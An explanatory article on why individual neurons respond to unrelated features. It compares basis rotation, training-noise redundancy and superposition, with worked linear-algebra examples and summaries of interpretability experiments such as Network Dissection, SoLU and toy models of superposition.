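# Why single neurons respond to unrelated features: basis rotation, training-noise redundancy and superposition

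## Neurons, features and polysemanticity

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the network does its task well. No programmer chooses the intermediate steps, so researchers have to examine the trained network to learn how it arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this, and its first candidate for a basic unit was the neuron. Researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This is called polysemanticity, after the linguists' term for a word with several meanings.

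Why single neurons respond to unrelated features is an open question that matters in practice. A network might have enough neurons for all the features it represents but mix those features across them, in which case a change of coordinates would separate them. Or it might represent more features than it has neurons, in which case no change of coordinates can give each feature its own neuron. The two cases can look the same to someone who inspects neurons one at a time. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary and a little linear algebra.

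### Activation vectors and feature directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is its activation vector, $h$. An activation vector with $m$ entries is a point in an $m$-dimensional space, and $m is the layer's width. A neuron is one coordinate of this vector. Neuron $j$ has the value $h_j$, and it responds to a property of the input if the presence of that property changes $h_j$.

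A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as a text being written in French or mentioning a dog. Feature $i$ has a value $f_i$ on every input, which is zero when the feature is inactive. Here $d$ is the number of features and $p$ is the probability that a given feature is active. Most properties are absent from most inputs, so $p$ is often small, and researchers then call the features sparse.

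The usual assumption is that a network represents each feature by a direction in the activation space. When feature $i$ is active, it adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the activation vector, scaled by the feature's value. This $w_i$ is the feature direction, and the whole activation vector is the sum of the contributions:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i$$

For two features and two neurons the sum comes to two lines:

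$$h_1 = f_1 w_{11} + f_2 w_{12}$$

$$h_2 = f_1 w_{21} + f_2 w_{22}$$

$w_{ji}$ is the amount that one unit of feature $i$ adds to neuron $j$. Suppose feature 1 is "written in French", with direction $(1, 0)$, and feature 2 is "mentions a dog", with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. A French text without a dog produces the activation vector $(1, 0)$, an English text with a dog produces $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a French text with a dog produces $(1.6, 0.8)$.

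Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give an architectural reason to expect this kind of storage. The next layer begins by multiplying the activation vector by a matrix. That single multiplication can read a feature that lies along a direction, while a more complex encoding would take several layers to decode. Linear classifiers can also read many concepts, including sentiment, from the activations of language models. Some features, however, do not reduce to a single direction. Bereska and Gavves cite work by Engels and colleagues on language models that represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which take two dimensions each. The sum is therefore an approximation for a trained network, though a good one for many features.

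### Neurons with one meaning and with several

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. In the two-line example, neuron 2 is monosemantic because only the dog feature changes its activation. Neuron 1 is polysemantic because its activation rises for both French and dogs.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) describes two neurons that respond to unrelated features. Neuron 233 in layer inception5a of the image classifier InceptionV1 seems to respond to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium reacts strongly to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions. A better-known InceptionV1 neuron, described in BlueDot Impact's *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability*, responds to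 cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and finding that they fall into distinct groups. This method is easy to apply, but its results are easy to over-interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top inputs for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. A coherent group of examples is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores information. The top examples also omit inputs that activate the neuron only mildly.

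If every neuron were monosemantic, an analyst could understand a network by identifying what each neuron represents and then following the weights between neurons. This method fails for polysemantic neurons because the activity of such a neuron does not determine which of its features is present, and a weight between two of them connects several features at once.

Neuroscience studies a related phenomenon, neurons that respond to combinations of task variables, under the name mixed selectivity.

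### Overlapping directions

Polysemanticity is a property of neurons, while superposition, the explanation for it that has attracted the most theory, is a property of feature directions. In superposition, the network stores recoverable features along directions that overlap. Features are recoverable if some procedure can compute their values from $h$ to a stated accuracy. Two directions overlap if their inner product, which for two neurons is $w_1 \cdot w_2 = w_{11}w_{12} + w_{21}w_{22}$, is not zero. If it is zero, the directions are orthogonal, or at right angles.

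Three small codes, each with two features and two neurons, show how the two notions come apart.

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | $w_1 \cdot w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | 0 |
| $(0.8, 0.6)$ | $(-0.6, 0.8)$ | $0.8f_1 - 0.6f_2$ | $0.6f_1 + 0.8f_2$ | 0 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $f_1 + 0.6f_2$ | $0.8f_2$ | 0.6 |

If two features have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by the same angle, to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still orthogonal, because rotating the whole space preserves every inner product, so the features are not in superposition. Shi and colleagues use a 45-degree rotation to argue that polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system.

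The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlap, so projecting the activation vector onto $w_1$ to read $f_1$ gives $f_1 + 0.6f_2$. The extra $0.6f_2$ is interference, the error that other active features cause when reading one feature. In this code, simple algebra can remove it because neuron 2 determines $f_2$ exactly. With a third feature, this correction would in general be impossible, and some overlap would be unavoidable because a plane holds only two mutually orthogonal directions.

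If two features overlap, at least one neuron must have a nonzero weight for both. This is because their inner product is the sum, over all neurons, of the product of the two features' weights on each neuron, and that sum can be nonzero only if at least one of the products is. The converse is false, since in the rotated code features share neurons without overlapping. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does not establish superposition.

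### What counts as a feature

Both judgements depend on a list of features. A neuron that responds to bats, whales and dogs has three meanings if the list consists of species, but one if the list contains "mammal". A neuron might also track a definite property that people have no word for, and it would then look polysemantic to every human observer.

Whether a layer has superposition depends just as much on the list of features. If neuron 1 is active for red things and neuron 2 for cars, the features "red" and "car" have orthogonal directions. If the list is instead "red but not a car", "a car but not red" and "a red car", the directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the third overlaps each of the others. All three features are recoverable because the layer produces a different activation vector for each, and a fourth for inputs that are neither red nor cars. Under this second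 list, the same two neurons, with the same weights, hold three features in superposition.

No definition in the literature removes this dependence. Bereska and Gavves distinguish two notions of a feature. The human-centred notion defines a feature as a meaningful property that people can put into words. The other makes no reference to people and defines features as the independent, repeatable units into which a network's representation decomposes. They prefer to treat features as the smallest units in which a network encodes knowledge. They also give an alternative from Bricken and colleagues, who define features as the elements that a network would ideally assign to individual neurons if it had unlimited neurons. This definition is convenient for studying superposition, but it assumes that a network with neurons to spare would become monosemantic, which is one of the points in dispute.

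In a toy network the experimenter chooses the features and can read their directions straight from the weights. In a trained network the features and the directions are both unknown, and researchers have to estimate them. A widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activation vectors of the first as sparse sums of learned directions. It computes a list of coefficients $a$ from the activation vector and then builds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from $n$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, where $n$ is usually larger than $m$:

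$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k v_k$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, the offsets $b$ and the directions $v_k$ so as to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} |a_k|$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The sum of the coefficients penalises using many directions at once, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each $v_k$ estimates one feature direction and $a_k$ estimates that feature's value. But the training rewards only accuracy and sparsity, and a set of directions can do well on both without being the set that the network uses.

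### Three explanations

Bereska and Gavves list three hypotheses about why polysemantic neurons are so common.

- The feature directions may be orthogonal to one another without lining up with the neurons, so that each neuron carries a share of several features.
- Noise during training, for instance from dropout, may lead the network to represent features redundantly, with each feature spread over several neurons, and this spreading may make the neurons polysemantic.
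- The network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, and may do so by giving them almost orthogonal directions, whose possible number grows exponentially with the width.

In the sum $h = \sum f_i w_i$, basis rotation requires no more features than neurons and keeps every inner product between different directions at zero. Training-noise redundancy gives each $w_i$ several sizeable entries where one would have been enough. Superposition in Bereska and Gavves's sense requires more features than neurons ($d > m$), so some inner products must be nonzero. The three can occur together. For example, a layer could spread its features across neurons for robustness and still hold more features than it has neurons.

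Bereska and Gavves call basis rotation a trivial scenario, but say it is possible even when the layer has a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture or training treats differently from other directions. A ReLU creates a privileged basis because it acts on each neuron separately.

Dropout, their example of training noise, sets a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of a layer's neurons to zero at each training step, so the network has to produce its output from the rest. After training, all neurons stay on. If a feature depends on a single neuron, the layer loses that feature whenever dropout removes the neuron, and the network makes errors. Training can reduce these errors by spreading the feature across several neurons, so that some of it remains at most steps.

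Shi and colleagues describe Bereska and Gavves as adopting superposition as a working hypothesis. Bereska and Gavves list superposition in their review among the core assumptions that the field still has to corroborate or refute. They also note that polysemanticity can arise incidentally, without any shortage of neurons.

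## Basis rotation

A rotated code needs neither a shortage of neurons nor noise during training, only orthogonal feature directions that point between the neuron axes.

### Two features at 45 degrees

Take the French and dog features again, with two neurons. In the aligned code the directions are $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, so neuron 1 has the value $f_1$ and neuron 2 the value $f_2$. Turning both directions by 45 degrees gives $w_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $w_2 = (-0.71, 0.71)$, where 0.71 is $1/\sqrt{2}$, rounded. The neurons then have the values

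$$h_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Text | $(f_1, f_2)$ | Aligned neurons | Rotated neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, no dog | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.71, 0.71)$ |
| English, with a dog | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(-0.71, 0.71)$ |
| French, with a dog | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 1.41)$ |

Each rotated neuron responds to both features. French text raises neuron 1's activation and mentions of dogs lower it, so the two effects cancel when a French text mentions a dog. Either feature raises neuron 2's activation. Someone who inspected only neuron 2 would find French texts and dog texts among those that activate it most, and would call it polysemantic.

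The directions are still orthogonal, since $0.71 \times (-0.71) + 0.71 \times 0.71 = 0$. Projecting the activation vector onto $w_1$ gives $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2} = f_1$, and projecting it onto $w_2$ gives $(h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2} = f_2$. For the French text with a dog, both projections come to the correct value, $1.41 \times 0.71 = 1$, with no interference. The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$, so applying $Q^\top$ to the rotated vector $Qh$ returns $h$ exactly.

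Nobody knows $Q$ beforehand in a trained network. Black and colleagues note that dimensionality reduction, which looks for a few directions that summarise many neurons, often finds linear combinations of neurons that encode single features. They compare these combinations to the population codes that neuroscientists describe in the motor cortex, where a group of cells jointly encodes a quantity.

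### Privileged bases

The neurons of a layer supply one set of axes for describing its activation vectors, and this basis is privileged if the architecture or the training singles those axes out. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain the opposite case with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. Suppose that someone multiplies every embedding $h$ by an invertible matrix $M$, and multiplies the weights $U$ that read the embeddings by $M^{-1}$:

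$$(U M^{-1})(M h) = U h$$

The network still computes the same function, although every coordinate has changed. There is therefore no reason for features in a purely linear layer to line up with neurons, since every rotated version of the layer works equally well.

A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately removes this freedom. With a ReLU, for example, an earlier rotation cannot in general be undone afterward, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(Qz)$ differs from $Q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. In the 45-degree code, an English text that is heavily about dogs, with $f = (0, 2)$, gives $(-1.41, 1.41)$, which the ReLU turns into $(0, 1.41)$. The French text with a dog, with $f = (1, 1)$, gives $(0, 1.41)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so later layers cannot tell the two texts apart. In the aligned code, the ReLU leaves both $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ unchanged.

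Alignment also makes the nonlinearity more useful. With 0.5 subtracted before the ReLU, an aligned dog neuron outputs zero for faint hints of a dog but still responds to clear mentions. In the rotated code, the same threshold on neuron 2 applies to the sum of the dog and French features, so a French text that doesn't mention a dog can activate it.

The conclusion is stronger for an idealised ReLU layer, where rotation cannot cause polysemanticity. Suppose every neuron is at zero when no feature is active, and each feature can occur alone with a positive value. The direction $w_i$ is then proportional to an output of the ReLU, so it has no negative entries. The inner product of two such directions is a sum of non-negative terms, so it can be zero only if no neuron has a nonzero weight for both features. Orthogonal features therefore never share a neuron.

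A layer can avoid this result by adding a constant to each neuron, large enough to keep every input to the ReLU positive. The rotated code then passes through intact, but the layer is linear on those inputs because the ReLU changes nothing. Many language models also use activation functions whose outputs can be negative. In those models, a separate nonlinearity on each neuron is a reason to expect features to align with neurons, but they may not. *Toy Models of Superposition* likewise treats a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether neurons are interpretable, not as a guarantee that features will align.

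### From an arbitrary basis to polysemantic neurons

The argument that rotation makes neurons polysemantic has four premises:

1. The network represents at most $m$ features and gives them mutually orthogonal directions.
2. Neither the architecture nor the training distinguishes the neuron axes from any other set of orthogonal axes.
3. If nothing distinguishes the neuron axes, training arrives at directions that are oriented at random with respect to the neurons.
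4. In a high-dimensional space, a randomly oriented direction of length 1 has some component along practically every axis, typically of size $1/\sqrt{m}$.

If all four hold, practically every neuron responds to practically every feature, but only weakly. In a layer with 1,280 neurons, a typical entry is about 0.028. This fits poorly with the best-known polysemantic neurons, such as InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars, which seem to respond strongly to a few features. A rotation that mixes only two or three axes would produce that pattern, but there is no reason to expect such a rotation if the orientation is random. The mismatch is only suggestive, because lists of top examples leave out weak responses.

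The argument holds in some parts of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, but not in others. A transformer alternates attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, with multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each entry of the result and multiplies by another matrix. The entries between the two multiplications form the MLP's hidden layer. The argument fails in this layer because the nonlinearity distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. Features in an MLP may still lie off the axes, but something else would have to cause this, such as chance at the start of training or a shortage of neurons.

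The residual stream is the vector that every block of the transformer reads from and adds its output to. Blocks read and write it through matrices, so the architecture gives its coordinates almost no special status. The argument is most plausible here, provided that training does not favour the coordinate axes either.

### Neurons compared with random directions

If features are oriented at random, a neuron should be no easier to interpret than a random direction. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made this comparison in a network trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. For a given neuron, they searched held-out images for those that activated it most. They then replaced the neuron with a random direction $v$ and searched the same images for those whose activation vectors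 had the largest projection onto $v$.

The images in each row shared recognisable properties, whether the row came from a neuron or a random direction. One MNIST neuron picked out digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer. They judged the rows by eye and computed no score.

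In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the judgement by eye with a measurement and reached the opposite result. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. Each unit of a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, and they marked the positions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared the marked region with the region labelled for each concept, dividing the area of their overlap by the area of their union. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

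The test used the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Bau and colleagues drew a rotation uniformly at random from all rotations of the 256-dimensional space. They scored the rotated layer in the same way and found 80% fewer unique detectors. When they turned the layer towards the random rotation in small steps, the count fell as the rotation grew.

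The rotated layer contains the same information, since the next layer can undo the rotation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checked that training can use this information. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% when they retrained on the original activations and to 51.7% when they retrained on randomly rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on objects. Interpretability fell in both, but more in the places network, which had more detectors to begin with.

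These experiments conflict less than their conclusions do, because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images that ranked highest along each direction. A trained layer places similar images near each other, so the extreme images along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Network Dissection measures how well a unit picks out a concept across the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues found cases where the two approaches gave different results for the same direction. For heads, the top images of a rotated unit looked highly consistent, but the unit overlapped less with the labelled heads across the dataset than the original unit did.

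The 80% drop is good evidence that the features in conv5 are not oriented at random, but weaker evidence that the units are monosemantic. The count includes only the best-matching concept for each unit, and it misses concepts that nobody labelled. Random directions also yielded about a fifth as many detectors as the original units.

Neurons can be much better than random axes, but some rotations may improve on them. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compares neurons with principal components, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much of the variation in the activations they capture. In the layer fc1, 42 components account for 80% of the variance, while the 2,782 highest-variance neurons are needed to account for the same share. In a user study on AlexNet, people also found visualisations of components more interpretable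 on average than those of neurons.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) extended the question to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what activates each neuron in GPT-2. A model then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI, where the team worked, released the explanations and their scores, and calls the explanations imperfect. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes the scores as generally quite low, and even lower for neurons in deeper layers.

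Bills and colleagues also applied the method to directions. They started with random directions, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction so that the explanation predicted its activations better, and repeated the last two steps. This differs from both image experiments because it searches for directions that are easy to explain. A high score would show that the layer contains such directions, but not whether random directions score as well as neurons, or whether the directions found are orthogonal, as basis rotation requires.

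Training choices can apparently shift a network towards a rotated code. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. This version was slightly more accurate than the one without batch normalisation (50.5% against about 50.0%) but had clearly fewer concept detectors. The researchers guess that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. They did not test this directly by looking for a rotation that would restore the lost detectors.

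### The residual stream and the Adam optimizer

The coordinates of the residual stream are not interchangeable in practice, though the stream seems a natural place to find a rotated code. Tim Dettmers had observed that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features were oriented at random, a large feature would spread over all the coordinates and none would stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6 somewhere in a test batch of 128 sequences.

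To avoid depending on that threshold, they used kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. For one activation vector with mean entry $\bar{h}$ it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(h_j - \bar{h})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(h_j - \bar{h})^2\right)^2}$$

The entries of a randomly oriented direction, or of a sum of such directions, behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. By contrast, a 1,280-entry vector with only one nonzero entry has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. An average kurtosis well above 3 therefore indicates a privileged basis, though a basis can be privileged even when the average is 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that the kurtosis of the model's residual stream activations was far above 3, and that it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations.

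They then removed possible causes one at a time. LayerNorm, the standard operation for rescaling the residual stream before each transformer block, treats coordinates individually to a small extent. Models using a version that doesn't do this still had the outliers and performed equally well. Rounding errors were another possible cause, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, but rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss much less than starting from a different random seed did.

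The most informative experiment built rotations into the model before training. One model used the same random rotation between the residual stream and every block, so the blocks shared one basis and the stream used another. A second model used a different rotation for each read from the stream and each write to it. Both models learned as well as the original, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream. The outliers reappeared in the blocks' shared basis in the first model but almost vanished in the second. The outliers therefore depend on the blocks computing in a common basis, and the transformer can perform well without them.

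That left the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so rotating the coordinates rotates the step with them. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, keeps running averages for each weight separately and divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. On the first step this ratio is 1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient. If the gradient is $(3, 1)$, Adam steps along $(1, 1)$, up to sign. In coordinates turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes $(1.41, 2.83)$, and Adam again steps along $(1, 1)$. In the original coordinates that step is $(1.41, 0)$, which points in a different direction from the first one. Adam thus treats the axes in which the network stores its weights differently from other directions.

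Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally named Adam as the most likely cause of the privileged basis, since an unidentified mechanism could still be at work. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, took up their suggestion to compare Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on small batches of data. The model trained with SGD showed no privileged basis. Caples, who worked on the follow-up, explains that SGD treats all directions the same, including aligned ones, and that a random start is exceedingly unlikely to be aligned. He also guesses that the alignment would persist if training began with Adam and switched to SGD.

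The rotation argument's premise about training is therefore false for the usual residual stream, although its premise about architecture nearly holds. It is less clear whether individual coordinates are also meaningful. The outliers occupied 20 to 60 of 1,280 coordinates (2% to 5%), and kurtosis measures the size of values, not what the coordinates represent. Most features could still be out of line with the axes.

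### Strengthening the basis with SoLU

If features in an MLP lie off the axes for want of a strong enough reason to align, a nonlinearity that rewards alignment more should make more neurons interpretable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed one, called SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive weights that sum to 1, with most of the weight on the largest inputs. The layer then multiplies each neuron's input by its weight. A feature that lies on a single neuron, such as $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, comes out almost unchanged, at about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$. If the feature is rotated so that it spreads evenly over four neurons, it becomes $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, which still has length 4 but comes out as $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, with length 1.

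People examined neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from, and tried to find a clear hypothesis for what activated it. They quickly found one for 35% of the neurons in ordinary transformers and 60% in SoLU transformers. The gain from SoLU was smaller in the largest models.

Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU restored the performance and kept the gain in interpretability, but it also let the network avoid SoLU's penalty. LayerNorm rescales a vector by its overall spread, so it enlarges an activation vector that SoLU has shrunk as a whole. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some features not aligned with neurons survived in this way as small activations. Such features are hard to see before the LayerNorm, where people inspected the neurons. If so, some features became easier to interpret while others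 were hidden more deeply.

The team took the results as moderate evidence for superposition. If a layer held only rotated features, and no more of them than it had neurons, it could give each feature its own neuron without losing information. The drop in performance fits better with a layer that has more features than neurons. But SoLU also changes the scale of the activations and perhaps the ease of training, which was the original reason for trying LayerNorm, so the drop doesn't reliably measure how many features lacked a neuron of their own. The rise from 35% to 60% shows that the choice of nonlinearity affects how interpretable neurons are, even in models that perform equally well.

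### Sparse computation in the neuron basis

These experiments date from 2022 and 2023. For some years afterwards, much interpretability research turned from neurons to learned directions, but recent results on language models have revived interest in neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose a verb form that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a behaviour.

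To test a circuit, they fixed every component outside it at its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They then fixed the circuit itself instead and checked whether the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons from the MLP hidden layers came close to a perfect result on both tests, and circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

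Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output, which the model adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden layer, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller as a result. They attribute the difference to the privileged basis. But the comparison involves more than a change of axes, because the hidden layer is also wider than the output (14,336 coordinates against 4,096 in this model), so features don't have to share coordinates as much. The rest of the gap to sparse autoencoders closed when they adopted a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution.

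Some of these neurons also have roles that people can interpret. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons in the chat-trained version of the model for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of 50 such questions.

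The neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic. The tests count the neurons that matter for one task, and the same neuron may do something unrelated in another. For example, one neuron in the group that promotes the answer "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". Small circuits are, however, evidence against a random rotation of the MLP's hidden layer, because such a rotation would spread each feature thinly over thousands of neurons and make small circuits unlikely.

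Another approach is to align features with the axes during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This privileges the axes even where a layer is linear, because rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros generally makes many of those zeros nonzero. The resulting circuits often contained neurons and residual-stream coordinates that matched natural concepts, but making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results on three language tasks, but presents four lines of evidence that the procedure for extracting the circuits misrepresents how the models work.

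### The limit of m features

Rotation by itself can account for at most $m$ features, however the network orients them. Suppose that the directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$ are nonzero and mutually orthogonal, and that some combination of them with coefficients $c_i$ adds up to zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i w_i = 0$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with any direction $w_k$ removes every other term and leaves $c_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 = 0$, so $c_k$ is zero. The directions are therefore linearly independent, and an $m$-dimensional space contains at most $m$ linearly independent vectors. A residual stream with 1,280 coordinates can therefore hold at most 1,280 orthogonal features.

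Zhou and colleagues found a hint that a shortage of neurons can also matter. They tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units, in a version that replaced the fully connected layers with an average over the image. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the layer had many more unique concept detectors. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few. Widening a layer does not by itself align a rotated code with the axes, so rotation alone does not predict this gain. However, a wider layer also has more units that could match some concept by chance, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of easing a shortage of neurons.

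If rotation fully explained why a layer's neurons respond to unrelated features, some orthogonal change of axes would make every coordinate monosemantic. Researchers can search for such rotations and compare them with the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. With $m + 1$ features in $m$ dimensions, the search must fail, because at least two feature directions overlap and a rotation preserves their inner product.

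## Superposition in toy models

In a rotated code, neurons respond to several features although no two feature directions overlap. To keep such codes apart from superposition, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions, and Shi and colleagues adopt the same definition. A set of features is in superposition if:

1. the direction of every feature in the set overlaps the direction of at least one other feature in the set, so that $w_i \cdot w_j \neq 0$;
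2. a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to a stated tolerance.

A decoder is any rule that takes the activation vector $h$ and returns an estimate $\hat{f}_i$ of each feature's value. The usual score for an estimate is

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}$$

The score $R_i^2$ is 1 if the estimate of feature $i$ is always right, and 0 if the estimate does no better than always guessing the feature's average. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the second condition requires $R_i^2 \geq 1 - \varepsilon$ for every feature in the set.

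The 45-degree code of the previous section meets the second condition perfectly but fails the first, because its directions are orthogonal. In a single neuron with the value $f_1 + f_2$, the two directions overlap, which meets the first condition, but the neuron fails the second because no decoder can recover how much each feature contributed if both vary freely.

The definition does not require more features than neurons. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ satisfy it, although two neurons can represent two features orthogonally. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues use the word "superposition" only when $d > m$, where some overlap is unavoidable.

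### The toy autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training ever produces superposition, so they used a network small enough to inspect completely. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. This one squeezes $d$ feature values into $m$ neurons, with $m < d$, and then reconstructs them:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so the first step is the familiar sum $h = \sum f_i w_i$.

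The input $f$ represents the activations of an imagined larger network that has a separate neuron for every feature. The experimenters generate it at random, setting each feature to zero with probability $1 - p$ and otherwise to a value drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The $m$ neurons of $h$ represent a real layer, which must hold the same features with fewer neurons. Multiplying by $W^\top$ projects $h$ onto each feature's direction, as the weights of a following layer might do. The model includes a ReLU because real networks apply a nonlinearity when they compute with their features. A positive bias $b_i$ can supply the average value of a feature that the layer does not store, and a negative one can remove weak interference.

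Training minimises a weighted squared error,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{d} I_i\,(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2\Big]$$

where the importance $I_i$ stands for how much feature $i$ helps with the network's task. Floppy ears, for instance, would have a high importance in a network that has to tell breeds of dog apart.

Writing out one estimate shows where the interference enters:

$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

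Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapt a known result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from overlap, whether positive or negative. Suppose two equally important features must fit into one dimension. Storing only the first, with $W = [1, 0]$, gives a loss of 1, while storing both in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$, gives a loss of 2.

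Because of the ReLU, some of this overlap causes no error. If feature $i$ is the only active one and has the value 1, the estimate for another feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)$. This is zero, and therefore correct, whenever the overlap is negative and the bias is not positive. Errors remain on inputs with several active features, but such inputs become rare as $p$ falls.

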